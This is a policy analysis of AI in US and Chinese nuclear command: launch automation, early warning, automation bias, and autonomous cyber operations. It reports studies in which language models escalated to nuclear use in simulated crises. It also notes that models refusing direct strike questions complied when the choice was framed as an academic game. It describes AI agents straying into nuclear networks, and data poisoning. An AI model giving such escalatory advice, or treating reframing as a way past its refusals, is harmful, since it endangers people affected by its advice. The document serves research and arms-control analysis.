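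Two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, also suggested automating the launch decision in a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They worried that faster and stealthier weapons would leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces according to responses chosen in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* maintains that no serious proposal of this kind has emerged, but that depends on what counts as serious. Lowther and McGiffin made their proposal publicly and in earnest, although Washington did not adopt it.

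AI Frontiers' discussion of faster weapons also contains an argument against its own conclusion. It warns that maneuvering hypersonic missiles can get much closer before radars detect them, which could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A leader who does not want a machine to decide might still conclude that no person can do so in four minutes. A government could instead rely on submarines and other forces that can survive an attack and answer it later. Short warning leads to automation only if a government insists on firing before the attack lands, and some governments may do so.

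If the temptation to give AI control over launch decisions is likely to grow, the best time to promise not to is before either country has done so. Neither country is known to have a program to cancel, contractors to compensate or commanders who depend on such a system. Shanahan expects states to become more likely to bring AI into nuclear command if there are no agreements or norms against it. He adds that merely believing a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing, so a promise may help even if it changes neither country's plans.

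The weakness of this reply is that leaders can easily abandon a promise that demanded little of them in peacetime. The Lima statement will not restrain a leader who expects to die within the hour. It could matter years earlier, when an official proposes an automatic launch system and a colleague can object that the president has already ruled it out. There is no public sign that this has happened in either country, or that the rule has changed what anyone builds or orders. The case for it therefore rests on a future in which the temptation to automate launch is stronger.

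### A limit on risk

A government could keep a promise of human control over the decision to launch and still make an accidental nuclear war more likely. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) therefore want the United States and China to agree on limits to risk as well as a role for humans. Under their proposal, the use of AI should not raise the risk of nuclear war, and each country should keep the chance of an accidental launch below a fixed number, such as one in ten million per year.

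The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. Early American rules specified which safety equipment reactor operators had to install. From the 1970s, regulators increasingly estimated how likely an accident was, and by 1986 they had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan illustrate the idea with the regulator's example of a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip cord or an automatic device.

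To apply this to nuclear command, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and follows each way it could develop. Suppose that an AI system invents a missile attack once every ten years. Other sensors fail to correct it one time in a thousand, the operators then miss it one time in a hundred, and the leader acts on the false warning one time in ten. All these figures are made up for illustration. The yearly chance of an accidental launch by this route is

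0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million, which would use up the entire allowance in Saltini and Pan's example. Now suppose that the operators come to trust the system so much that they miss half of the errors that reach them. The risk becomes fifty times as high. The same people are in the loop, and the Lima promise is kept in both cases.

The inputs to the calculation are hard to estimate because there is no record of accidental nuclear wars to draw on. The failures may also share a cause. An intruder who corrupts the sensor data might corrupt the backup too, making it far more likely that both fail than separate tests of each would suggest. Saltini and Pan concede that such methods handle human and organizational failures poorly, and that it may be impossible to estimate the risk with confidence. They argue that even this result would be useful, because it would show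 how little assurance a promise of human control provides.

The number would also be hard to use as a diplomatic rule, because each government would have to calculate it from the most secret details of its own command system, and the other would have to trust the result. It could be more useful within a single military. An official deciding whether to approve a new warning tool could ask how the tool changes the number and which assumption affects it most. In the example above, that assumption is how often the operators catch a mistake, which Strategic Command or its Chinese counterpart could test in exercises without telling the other side anything.

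## AI in early warning and in advice to leaders

Leaders deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons cannot see for themselves whether missiles are coming. They rely on a warning, their officers' opinion of how reliable it is, and a list of options. Software helps produce all three, but the Lima promise does not cover any of them.

### The minutes between launch and decision

No government publishes a timetable for these minutes, so the one below is a rough reconstruction for a 30-minute flight. It draws on public estimates, including Bruce Blair's estimate that warning crews had about three minutes to make a first judgment.

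| Minutes after launch | What people do | What software does or could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Wait for the first infrared data | Pick the heat of a missile out of the background |
| 1–4 | Judge whether the alarm is real | Combine sensors and filter out debris and sunlight |
| 4–10 | Hold conferences and reach the president | Predict targets and arrival times |
| 10–18 | Explain the options; the president decides | Write, rank and model the options |
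| 18–22 | Send the order and launch | Compose and route the message |
| 30 | The first warheads land | |

Officers use the first emergency conference only to assess the warning. If it holds up, they convene a missile attack conference to confirm the details and prepare a response. Hays (2026, *On the Precipice*) thinks data from the main infrared satellites might be enough to wake the president, but officers would still need confirmation from a second kind of sensor. That usually means waiting until the missiles rise above a radar's horizon. If a submarine fires from near the coast, the confirmation may come too late to be much use.

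The first American missile-warning radars needed computers to filter out clutter, and by the 1970s satellites were using automated recognition to tell missile plumes from other heat sources. AI would mostly change how officers assess an alarm. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Hays also describes plans for AI that would divide tracking among many radars and satellites and keep it going if an attack disabled some of them. Officers would see one combined result, as they already do with Pathfinder.

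### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computers. Officers convened a conference to assess the threat and checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. They did not go on to convene a missile attack conference.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made displays in American command posts show incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The displays differed between command posts, and the sensors showed no attack.

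On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported five missiles coming from the United States. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, treated the report as a false alarm. *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026) stresses that Petrov knew the system was new and untested, and that he had only one alarm to weigh. Petrov later said he had not expected a real first strike to begin with only five missiles.

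In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were working properly and the fault was in the computers that passed their data to the officers, so people could bypass the computers and ask the sensor stations directly. Petrov did not have that option in the first minutes, because the satellites themselves were wrong and Soviet radar could not yet have detected the missiles. He had to rely on his expectation of how the Americans would attack, which was sensible but would have failed against a real attack that began with a few missiles.

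AI might well have prevented the 1983 alarm, since software can learn to recognize sunlit clouds. But if every sensor's data reach the officers through one program, they could lose the ability to check each sensor separately, which helped in 1979 and 1980. They would need another way to see what each sensor has detected.

### What a second sensor is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on keeping sensors separate. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that a warning system produces one false alarm a year and almost never misses a real attack, and that the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. In a thousand years there would be about a thousand false alarms and one true one. The chance that a given alarm is real is

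0.001 / (0.001 + 1) ≈ 0.1%.

Now add a second sensor that works independently, also almost never misses an attack, and repeats only 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. Both sensors would then be wrong together once in a thousand years, which is as often as an attack happens. When both report missiles, the chance that the attack is real is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.001) = 50%.

Suppose that engineers then process the data from both sensors with the same software, which tends to make the same mistake twice. If the second sensor now repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance falls to

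0.001 / (0.001 + 0.5) ≈ 0.2%.

The officers would see two sensors in agreement in either case, and they could not tell from their screens whether the agreement meant 50% or 0.2%.

The same arithmetic can compare independence with better detection. In the table, "improved" means that AI removes nine out of ten false alarms from the first sensor without missing any attacks.

| Arrangement | False alarms left per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
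|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 0.1% |
| One improved sensor | 0.1 | 1% |
| Two sensors, shared software | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Two sensors, shared and improved software | 0.05 | 2% |
| Two independent sensors, no improvement | 0.001 | 50% |

In early warning, a tenfold improvement in detection is worth far less than a second assessment that does not share the first one's faults. It would be best to have both, but a military might get the improvement by merging systems that used to be separate, and so lose the independent check.

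These figures are for an ordinary year. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack in the coming week at 1 in 100. The chance of a false alarm in the same week is about 1 in 52, so an alarm from a single sensor would be real about a third of the time. An alarm from two sensors would be real about half the time if they share software, and over 99% of the time if they are independent. A crisis therefore makes every alarm more believable, whether true or false, and gives leaders the most reason to ask whether the two sensors are really independent.

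Separate hardware does not guarantee that two warning systems are independent. Their programs may have been trained on the same simulated attacks, or one sensor may be aimed using data from the other. Hays raises a related problem with the newer American satellites, which are cheaper and more numerous. Many lack the strict certification that nuclear command systems normally require, and it is unclear how much weight officers should give their data.

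### Better detection and more time

Scharre and Depp argued in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that well-designed AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and by making a country's forces better able to survive an attack and retaliate. Both improvements would make it easier for a leader to wait when unsure whether an alarm is real.

Faster processing by AI could also give leaders longer to decide, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025). Hays adds that clearer data would allow longer conferences with more people. That seems right, but the missile's flight time limits the gain. If AI cut the crews' assessment in the timetable above from three minutes to one, the president would have ten minutes to decide instead of eight.

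Software could provide much more warning, perhaps hours, by detecting preparations for an attack before any launch, such as missile trucks leaving their bases. But this evidence would be far more ambiguous than a rocket plume, because armies also move their missiles to protect them. Hays worries that predictive software could suggest striking first before political leaders have properly examined the idea.

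The president may also not get the minutes that AI saves, because a military could use them to launch sooner or to examine more targets. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays, who broadly supports modernization, advises planners to put resilience ahead of speed. Scharre and Depp also make their case conditional on avoiding automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Avoiding this bias depends on the operators as much as on the software.

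### Whether people correct the machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After some practice, each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to identify each. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. They were told the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters made some of it wrong.

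People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with a moderate background in AI were apparently the most ready to defer to it. They changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. Some of these changes may have corrected mistakes, so the figures measure reliance on advice, not error.

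A later experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured the errors directly. The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched from their own answer to a wrong one from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group.

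Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Looking only at trials in which it was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed its advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Training may explain the difference, though the experiment could not establish that. The two groups also took part three years apart.

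Both groups made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice, much more often. They did so in 44–45% of trials, and the cadets did no better than the public. In a warning center, that mistake could mean dismissing a real attack. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under stress. Hays uses the same disaster to warn that automation can leave too little time for thought. The two readings are compatible but suggest different remedies, since telling officers to be more skeptical of computers would not have helped that crew.

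The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested. That response is reasonable, but it could be dangerous in a warning center. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Petrov had an advantage because he did not trust his system, whereas operators of a warning program that makes one mistake in ten years get almost no practice in catching mistakes.

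These results do not give an error rate for a real warning center. The cadets worked alone for a few seconds, while warning officers work in trained teams and can telephone a radar station. But the cadets could see the aircraft, whereas an officer looking at a fused display has no picture of the missile to check. The nearest equivalent is data from a sensor that reaches the officer by a separate route. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they notice a danger when the machine gives no warning.

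### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could also shape the advice that reaches a leader, so researchers have tested what they recommend in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play the leaders of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, but later work has followed the study's approach.

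In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Both sides moved simultaneously on each turn. Each model declared an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

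Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear step it had chosen. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

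GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. This is worrying for any use of language models when missiles may be minutes away. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. There were only 21 games, and each had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play for victory. No human teams played the same games for comparison.

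*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method that allowed many more trials. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries in the deciding role. Eight American and Chinese models chose from a fixed list of actions and answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers, and also most often chose not to escalate at all.

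Differences in method help explain the gap between 1.9% of answers and 86% of games. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while Payne counted a game if a model used a nuclear weapon at any point in a long contest against an opponent that was also escalating. Neither figure predicts what a model would advise in a real crisis, and newer models have since replaced those in both studies.

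The more useful result for a military is that the advice was unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, reordering the possible answers each time, the model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the question included added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since countries are in different positions. But an officer who asks only once can't tell from the answer that a second try might produce a different one.

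*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) tested nine models in a contest over an invented resource in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game. A government that relied on a model's built-in refusals could therefore lose that protection if a request were worded differently.

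### Four possible rules

Governments could respond with a rule on the technology, the people, the sensors or the advice. The table matches a simple version of each rule with the closest published proposal. Only the technology rule has a close match, and none of the four rules is part of a US–China agreement.

| Possible rule | Closest proposal | What a government would give up |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in early warning | Getto would keep AI out of nuclear command entirely | Better filtering of false alarms |
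| No alert reaches leaders until a person has assessed it | France, Britain and the United States promised human control over actions "critical to informing" nuclear decisions | A little speed |
| A sensor that does not depend on AI has to confirm every warning | Hays wants independent sensors to confirm warnings, but does not require them to be free of AI | The savings from merging systems, and some speed |
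| No AI recommends a nuclear launch | Shanahan wants disclosure of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options | Faster planning |

A full ban is the easiest rule to explain. Getto, a recent graduate, proposes one alongside weaker limits on other military AI in an article on the blog of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which notes that the opinions are his own. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as AI, which would be hard because software has been recognizing missile plumes for half a century. The ban would also outlaw a program that could tell a missile from a sunlit cloud, which is hard to justify given that a Soviet early-warning system confused the two in 1983.

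A ban on unattended alerts would require little change, because both militaries presumably have people watching the screens already. The three Western governments made their broader promise in a 2022 UN paper, according to the Arms Control Association. The ban would be weak, because an officer with three minutes and a single fused display would satisfy it. In the cadet experiment, a person reviewed every piece of advice, and some of the wrong advice still got through.

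Independent confirmation most directly addresses the problem in the probability example. The rule has to cover the whole route from the sensor to the officer, so two sensors that feed the same program should count as one. The rule would be hardest to keep when an attacker had disabled one kind of sensor, because a true warning could not then be confirmed. A government would probably insist on an exception for that case. But officers would also see satellite data go missing after an accidental cyber intrusion, so the exception could remove the protection when it was most needed.

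The experiments with language models support a ban on AI launch recommendations, at least for now. But planning software can also recommend an option implicitly. If a program lists five options and puts a nuclear strike first, a tired official may treat its position in the list as advice. A workable ban would also have to cover how software ranks options, and perhaps which options it includes. Shanahan's disclosure rule is weaker but much easier to adopt, and it would at least let a president ask for the same assessment from people who had not used the model.

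Of the four, independent confirmation looks the most valuable. It allows AI to improve each sensor and does not depend on one officer's skepticism. The United States says it already does something close to this, so Washington would mainly have to promise not to weaken the practice as it modernizes.

### Why the launch rule was easier

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including China and the United States, have made some form of the launch promise, according to Jensen and colleagues. A rule on early warning would affect systems that both countries are building now.

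The United States is replacing a few large warning satellites, which a former head of Strategic Command called "big, fat, juicy targets", with many more in several orbits. The new network should be harder to destroy, but it will also produce far more data of uneven quality, and AI is an obvious way to sort it. Hays reports that Washington has made no explicit decision to put AI into the most critical steps of nuclear command. Scharre and Depp say that work on nuclear uses of AI has nonetheless continued, for example in protecting command networks from cyberattack.

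China's move toward launch on warning, which the Pentagon calls "early warning counterstrike", relies on infrared satellites and large ground radars. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military says the satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and get a warning to a command center within three or four minutes. This equipment is newer than its American counterpart, so its operators have had less time to find its faults.

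The two governments may also fear different mistakes. China has a smaller arsenal and worries that an attack might destroy it before its leaders know what is happening. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike can push a country to adopt AI more quickly, and fear of falling behind can push it toward launch on warning. Shanahan adds that a country may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if AI helps a rival track its mobile missiles and submarines. A rule that makes leaders wait for a second sensor reduces false alarms but increases the risk of reacting too late. The United States can accept that tradeoff more easily because it has many missiles at sea.

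Secrecy is another obstacle, because a government that described how its warning system can fail would show its rival how to blind or deceive it. Checking the software itself would be even harder.

Yet each country has an unusually strong interest in how well the other's warning system works, because it would be the target of any missiles launched after a false alarm. Some Chinese experts also worry about the technology. Su and colleagues quote Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai specialist in cyber policy, who argues that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could make people doubt those systems in an emergency.

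As a possible first step, each government could say publicly that it treats a warning as confirmed only when two separate kinds of sensor agree and do not share software that could make both wrong. This would reveal little about how well any sensor works. The United States already publicly describes the first part of this practice, requiring two kinds of sensor to agree. China has not said whether it follows a similar practice, and its new system may not yet have enough independent sensors to make the promise honestly.

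## AI that acts without an order: autonomous strikes and cyberattacks on nuclear command

An AI system with no nuclear role could start a nuclear crisis by breaking into a nuclear command network. The Lima promise would not prevent this, because a person would still decide whether to launch. The rule that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would apply only if the break-in counted as a major military action.

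### How an intrusion could become a nuclear crisis

The danger comes from entanglement, the dependence of nuclear and conventional forces on the same equipment. If one satellite relays orders to both warships and nuclear bombers, disabling it to cut off the warships also cuts off the bombers. Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command networks would add to this risk, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

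Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides an AI crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis involving a cyber tool might begin when, during a standoff over Taiwan, one military orders an AI agent to disable the other's ordinary communications. The agent spreads to a relay that also serves nuclear forces, and data stop reaching a nuclear command post. The victim does not know whether anyone ordered this, so it puts its missiles on alert and perhaps strikes back.

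The attacker has the first chance to prevent this, by giving the agent a list of permitted targets and making it stop when it reaches anything else. But the attacker may not know its rival's network well, and a shared relay can look like any other machine. Even rare mistakes add up when software works through thousands of machines. Suppose that one machine in 1,000 also serves nuclear forces, and that the agent fails to recognize one in ten of those. (Both figures are invented.) Each machine it enters then carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake. Over 5,000 machines, the chance of at least one such mistake is

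1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The officer who approved the operation made one decision, and the agent made the other 5,000.

The victim could protect itself in advance by separating its nuclear networks from its conventional ones. This requires no agreement with anyone, but it is expensive, and nuclear forces would lose the backup routes that shared networks provide. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the Track II dialogue, says in his reply to Sisson that technical separation may be impractical or even counterproductive, because many missiles, bombers and satellite channels serve both nuclear and conventional missions. He would rather improve how officials interpret a failure or an activation signal in real time.

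That judgment would be difficult, because investigators might recognize the code and still not know whether anyone had ordered it into that particular relay. A Chinese officer who found American software in a missile command network would also have reason to suspect a deliberate attack. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, points to the American "left-of-launch" strategy, which aims to disable enemy missiles before they are fired, partly through cyber operations against their command systems. The culprit might also be a third country. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), AI-enabled weapons give even states without nuclear arms new ways to disrupt a stronger rival's forces. A quick message from the attacker could help, although a government that had attacked on purpose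 would also call it an accident.

How the victim responds depends largely on whether it fears losing its ability to retaliate. A government with submarines at sea and several independent ways to reach them can investigate before it responds. One that relies on a few links to land-based missiles has more reason to move those missiles out of their bases, which its rival could mistake for preparation to attack. Jiang recommends parallel systems, so that no single failure can cut off command, and switches that shut down a misbehaving AI. He expects classic deterrence to keep working as long as each side can reliably strike back.

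The two countries often accuse each other of hacking without going on nuclear alert. In October 2025, China's security ministry said that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's national time service since 2022. Both governments evidently tolerate a good deal of intrusion in peacetime. But as far as the public knows, none of these operations cut off nuclear warning during a military standoff, so they are weak evidence of how leaders would react to one that did. Backup links look like the most dependable remedy because they also help against deliberate attacks and do not require either government to believe the other.

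### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Sisson and Jiang published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and add protections for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and health care.

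Neither of these rules would stop a president from ordering such an attack. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggested a broader pledge in his reply to Sisson, under which neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command at all. Jiang had also gone further in May, asking both governments to explore a commitment not to attack the AI systems inside each other's nuclear command, including by data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that an AI system learns from or relies on. Under Sisson's rule, the United States could keep its left-of-launch strategy as long as a human gave the order. Kahl's pledge would be a real concession, because the United States would have to carry out such operations without AI.

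Sisson's rule also misses cases like the Taiwan example, where a human initiated the operation, but against an ordinary network, and nobody chose to attack nuclear command. To cover such cases, the rule would have to require an AI tool to get fresh approval from a person before entering any system that might serve nuclear forces, and to stop if it could not get it. Espionage complicates this further, because both governments presumably want to keep spying on each other's nuclear forces, and a victim who finds an intruder cannot easily tell whether the aim is to steal data or to prepare an attack.

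Jiang recognizes that nuclear command may be spread across many civilian and dual-use systems, and wants the two sides to explore how to identify and avoid the ones that could cause a misunderstanding. But a government that listed its shared relays would show its rival how its command system is laid out. If the rule protected every shared relay, a military could also shield its conventional communications by sending a little nuclear traffic along the same route. A short list of systems whose purpose is already obvious, such as early-warning satellites and the main command centers, would be easier to agree on but would leave many shared systems unprotected.

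Jiang's May paper also proposes a ban on unmanned platforms that carry nuclear weapons, starting in disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Yuan (2026) includes autonomous nuclear weapons systems in a review of Chinese military interest in AI, so the concern is not purely theoretical. Unmanned platforms could still keep the Lima promise if a person controlled the launch remotely. But if an unmanned nuclear-armed submarine strayed or lost contact, no crew would be aboard to notice the problem or explain it to anyone.

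Finally, Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the term to justify different degrees of autonomy. Experts in the Track II dialogue have had to compile separate American and Chinese lists of terms, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains.

The two countries may also differ on the purpose of human control. Jiang writes that human control over nuclear weapons should prevent "other people or machines" from making unauthorized decisions, and so secure the leadership's absolute control. American policy on ordinary weapons emphasizes the judgment of commanders and operators. A colonel who approved a strike on his own judgment would satisfy the American policy, but perhaps not a policy that puts the leadership's authority first. A useful definition of human control would specify who must decide, what that person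 must know, how much time they need and whether they can still stop the machine. Sun would also require governments to show that the control is real, because the human role in many systems is little more than formal approval.

### "Major", "autonomous" and "involved"

Two of Bessent's three statements could work as military rules. One is that no major operation should begin without human involvement, and the other is that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. The third covers "any" military decision AI makes. Taken literally, it would require a person to approve every turn a drone makes, so he was probably speaking loosely.

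"Major" could refer to the size of an action or to its consequences. If it means size, the rule covers a bombing campaign but probably not a silent intrusion into a single relay. The rule would cover the intrusion if "major" refers to consequences, but an officer may not know beforehand that a small action will have serious effects. A list of targets would be more practical. The two governments could agree to treat any action against nuclear command, early-warning satellites or the other's home territory as major, whatever its size.

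The Pentagon defines an "autonomous" weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that a person is watching and can stop. Bessent may have meant something narrower, such as an AI that acts with no supervision.

"Involved" is the weakest of the three words because it could mean that a person approves each attack, supervises with the power to stop one, or merely switches the system on. Even individual approval can mean little. Getto imagines an operator who has to approve a thousand targets in a twelve-hour shift, which allows 43 seconds for each. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that asking the overseer to approve a particular strike comes far too late in the process. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports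 similar concerns from a September 2026 hearing in Washington.

The table applies both rules to four cases.

| Case | What a person decides | What the AI decides | Starting rule | Autonomy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defense | To switch on the automatic mode | Which missiles to intercept | Kept | Unclear, if the defensive battle is large |
| Drone swarm | To attack an area | Which targets to hit | Kept | Broken, if the attack is major |
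| Automated cyber defense | To install the system | When to respond, and against whom | Probably does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Blockade by unmanned ships | To impose the blockade | Whether to fire on a particular ship | Kept | Unclear, if one shot is not "major" |

Neither government would accept a rule that disarmed its missile defenses, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. Automatic interception is fairly easy to justify as long as the system fires only at missiles in flight. It becomes riskier if the system can attack launchers or satellites. Jiang fears that the United States could put interceptors, lasers or jammers on commercial Starlink satellites as part of Golden Dome, its planned missile shield. If an automatic system jammed a Chinese satellite, China could not tell whether anyone had ordered the interference, as with the stray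 cyber tool.

A drone swarm could destroy nuclear weapons by accident. Some Chinese missiles, such as the DF-26, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. An American officer might send drones to destroy conventional missile trucks, and they might also hit some carrying nuclear warheads. The attack would comply with a rule that a human must start the operation, but China would still have lost part of its nuclear force and might conclude that the Americans were trying to eliminate the rest.

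Automated cyber defense fits Bessent's wording worst. Jiang describes a scenario in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. Each step may be too small to count as major, even if together they amount to a serious clash. A simple remedy would be to let defensive software block intruders on its own network but require human approval before it acts on anyone else's.

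In a blockade, a leader makes the political decision, but one unmanned ship could start a war by firing on a freighter or its escort. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that an autonomous border patrol might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. Kahl proposes that a human authorize any use of weapons in peacetime and routine encounters, such as when one navy shadows another. That would be a good rule for the weeks before a blockade. Once the blockade began, the attacker could jam the ships' communications, so commanders would have to decide in advance whether a ship that lost contact should hold its fire. Holding fire would be safer, but it would also give the attacker a reason to jam.

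### American and Chinese policy on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the U.S. Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023), but designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks are exempt.

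The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so the most prominent American safeguard on autonomous weapons does not apply to the cyber tool in the Taiwan example. Other rules on cyber operations might apply.

The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update it and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the existing directive to specific weapons.

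Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notifying Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill (Coons and Reed, 2026), would set legal requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons. The 90 days ran out in early September, and by early December there was no public sign of a revised directive. If Washington takes the Shenzhen rule seriously, that revision is the obvious place to define "major" and "involved".

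China supports restrictions on autonomous weapons but defines the unacceptable ones very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it listed five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper is usually read as requiring all five, and hardly any military would want a weapon that met that definition. Under that reading, a drone that chooses its own targets but can be switched off would be acceptable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that thresholds of this kind exclude most of the systems that militaries have deployed or soon will. Critics of the American definition say it is too broad and could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

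A government that used the Chinese definition could promise never to let AI act autonomously and still deploy almost anything it is now developing. Chinese officials sometimes go further in public. A defense ministry spokesman said AI weapons should always operate under human control, according to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*. But the 2022 definition covers only lethal weapons, so it is no more help against a stray cyber tool than the American directive. The Arms Control Association points out that participants in the international talks on autonomous weapons have also focused noticeably less on nuclear risks than on other dangers.

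### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, which refused to let the military use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's request. On 27 February the administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, with six months to phase it out, and the Pentagon then formally labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Fudan Development Institute's *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*.

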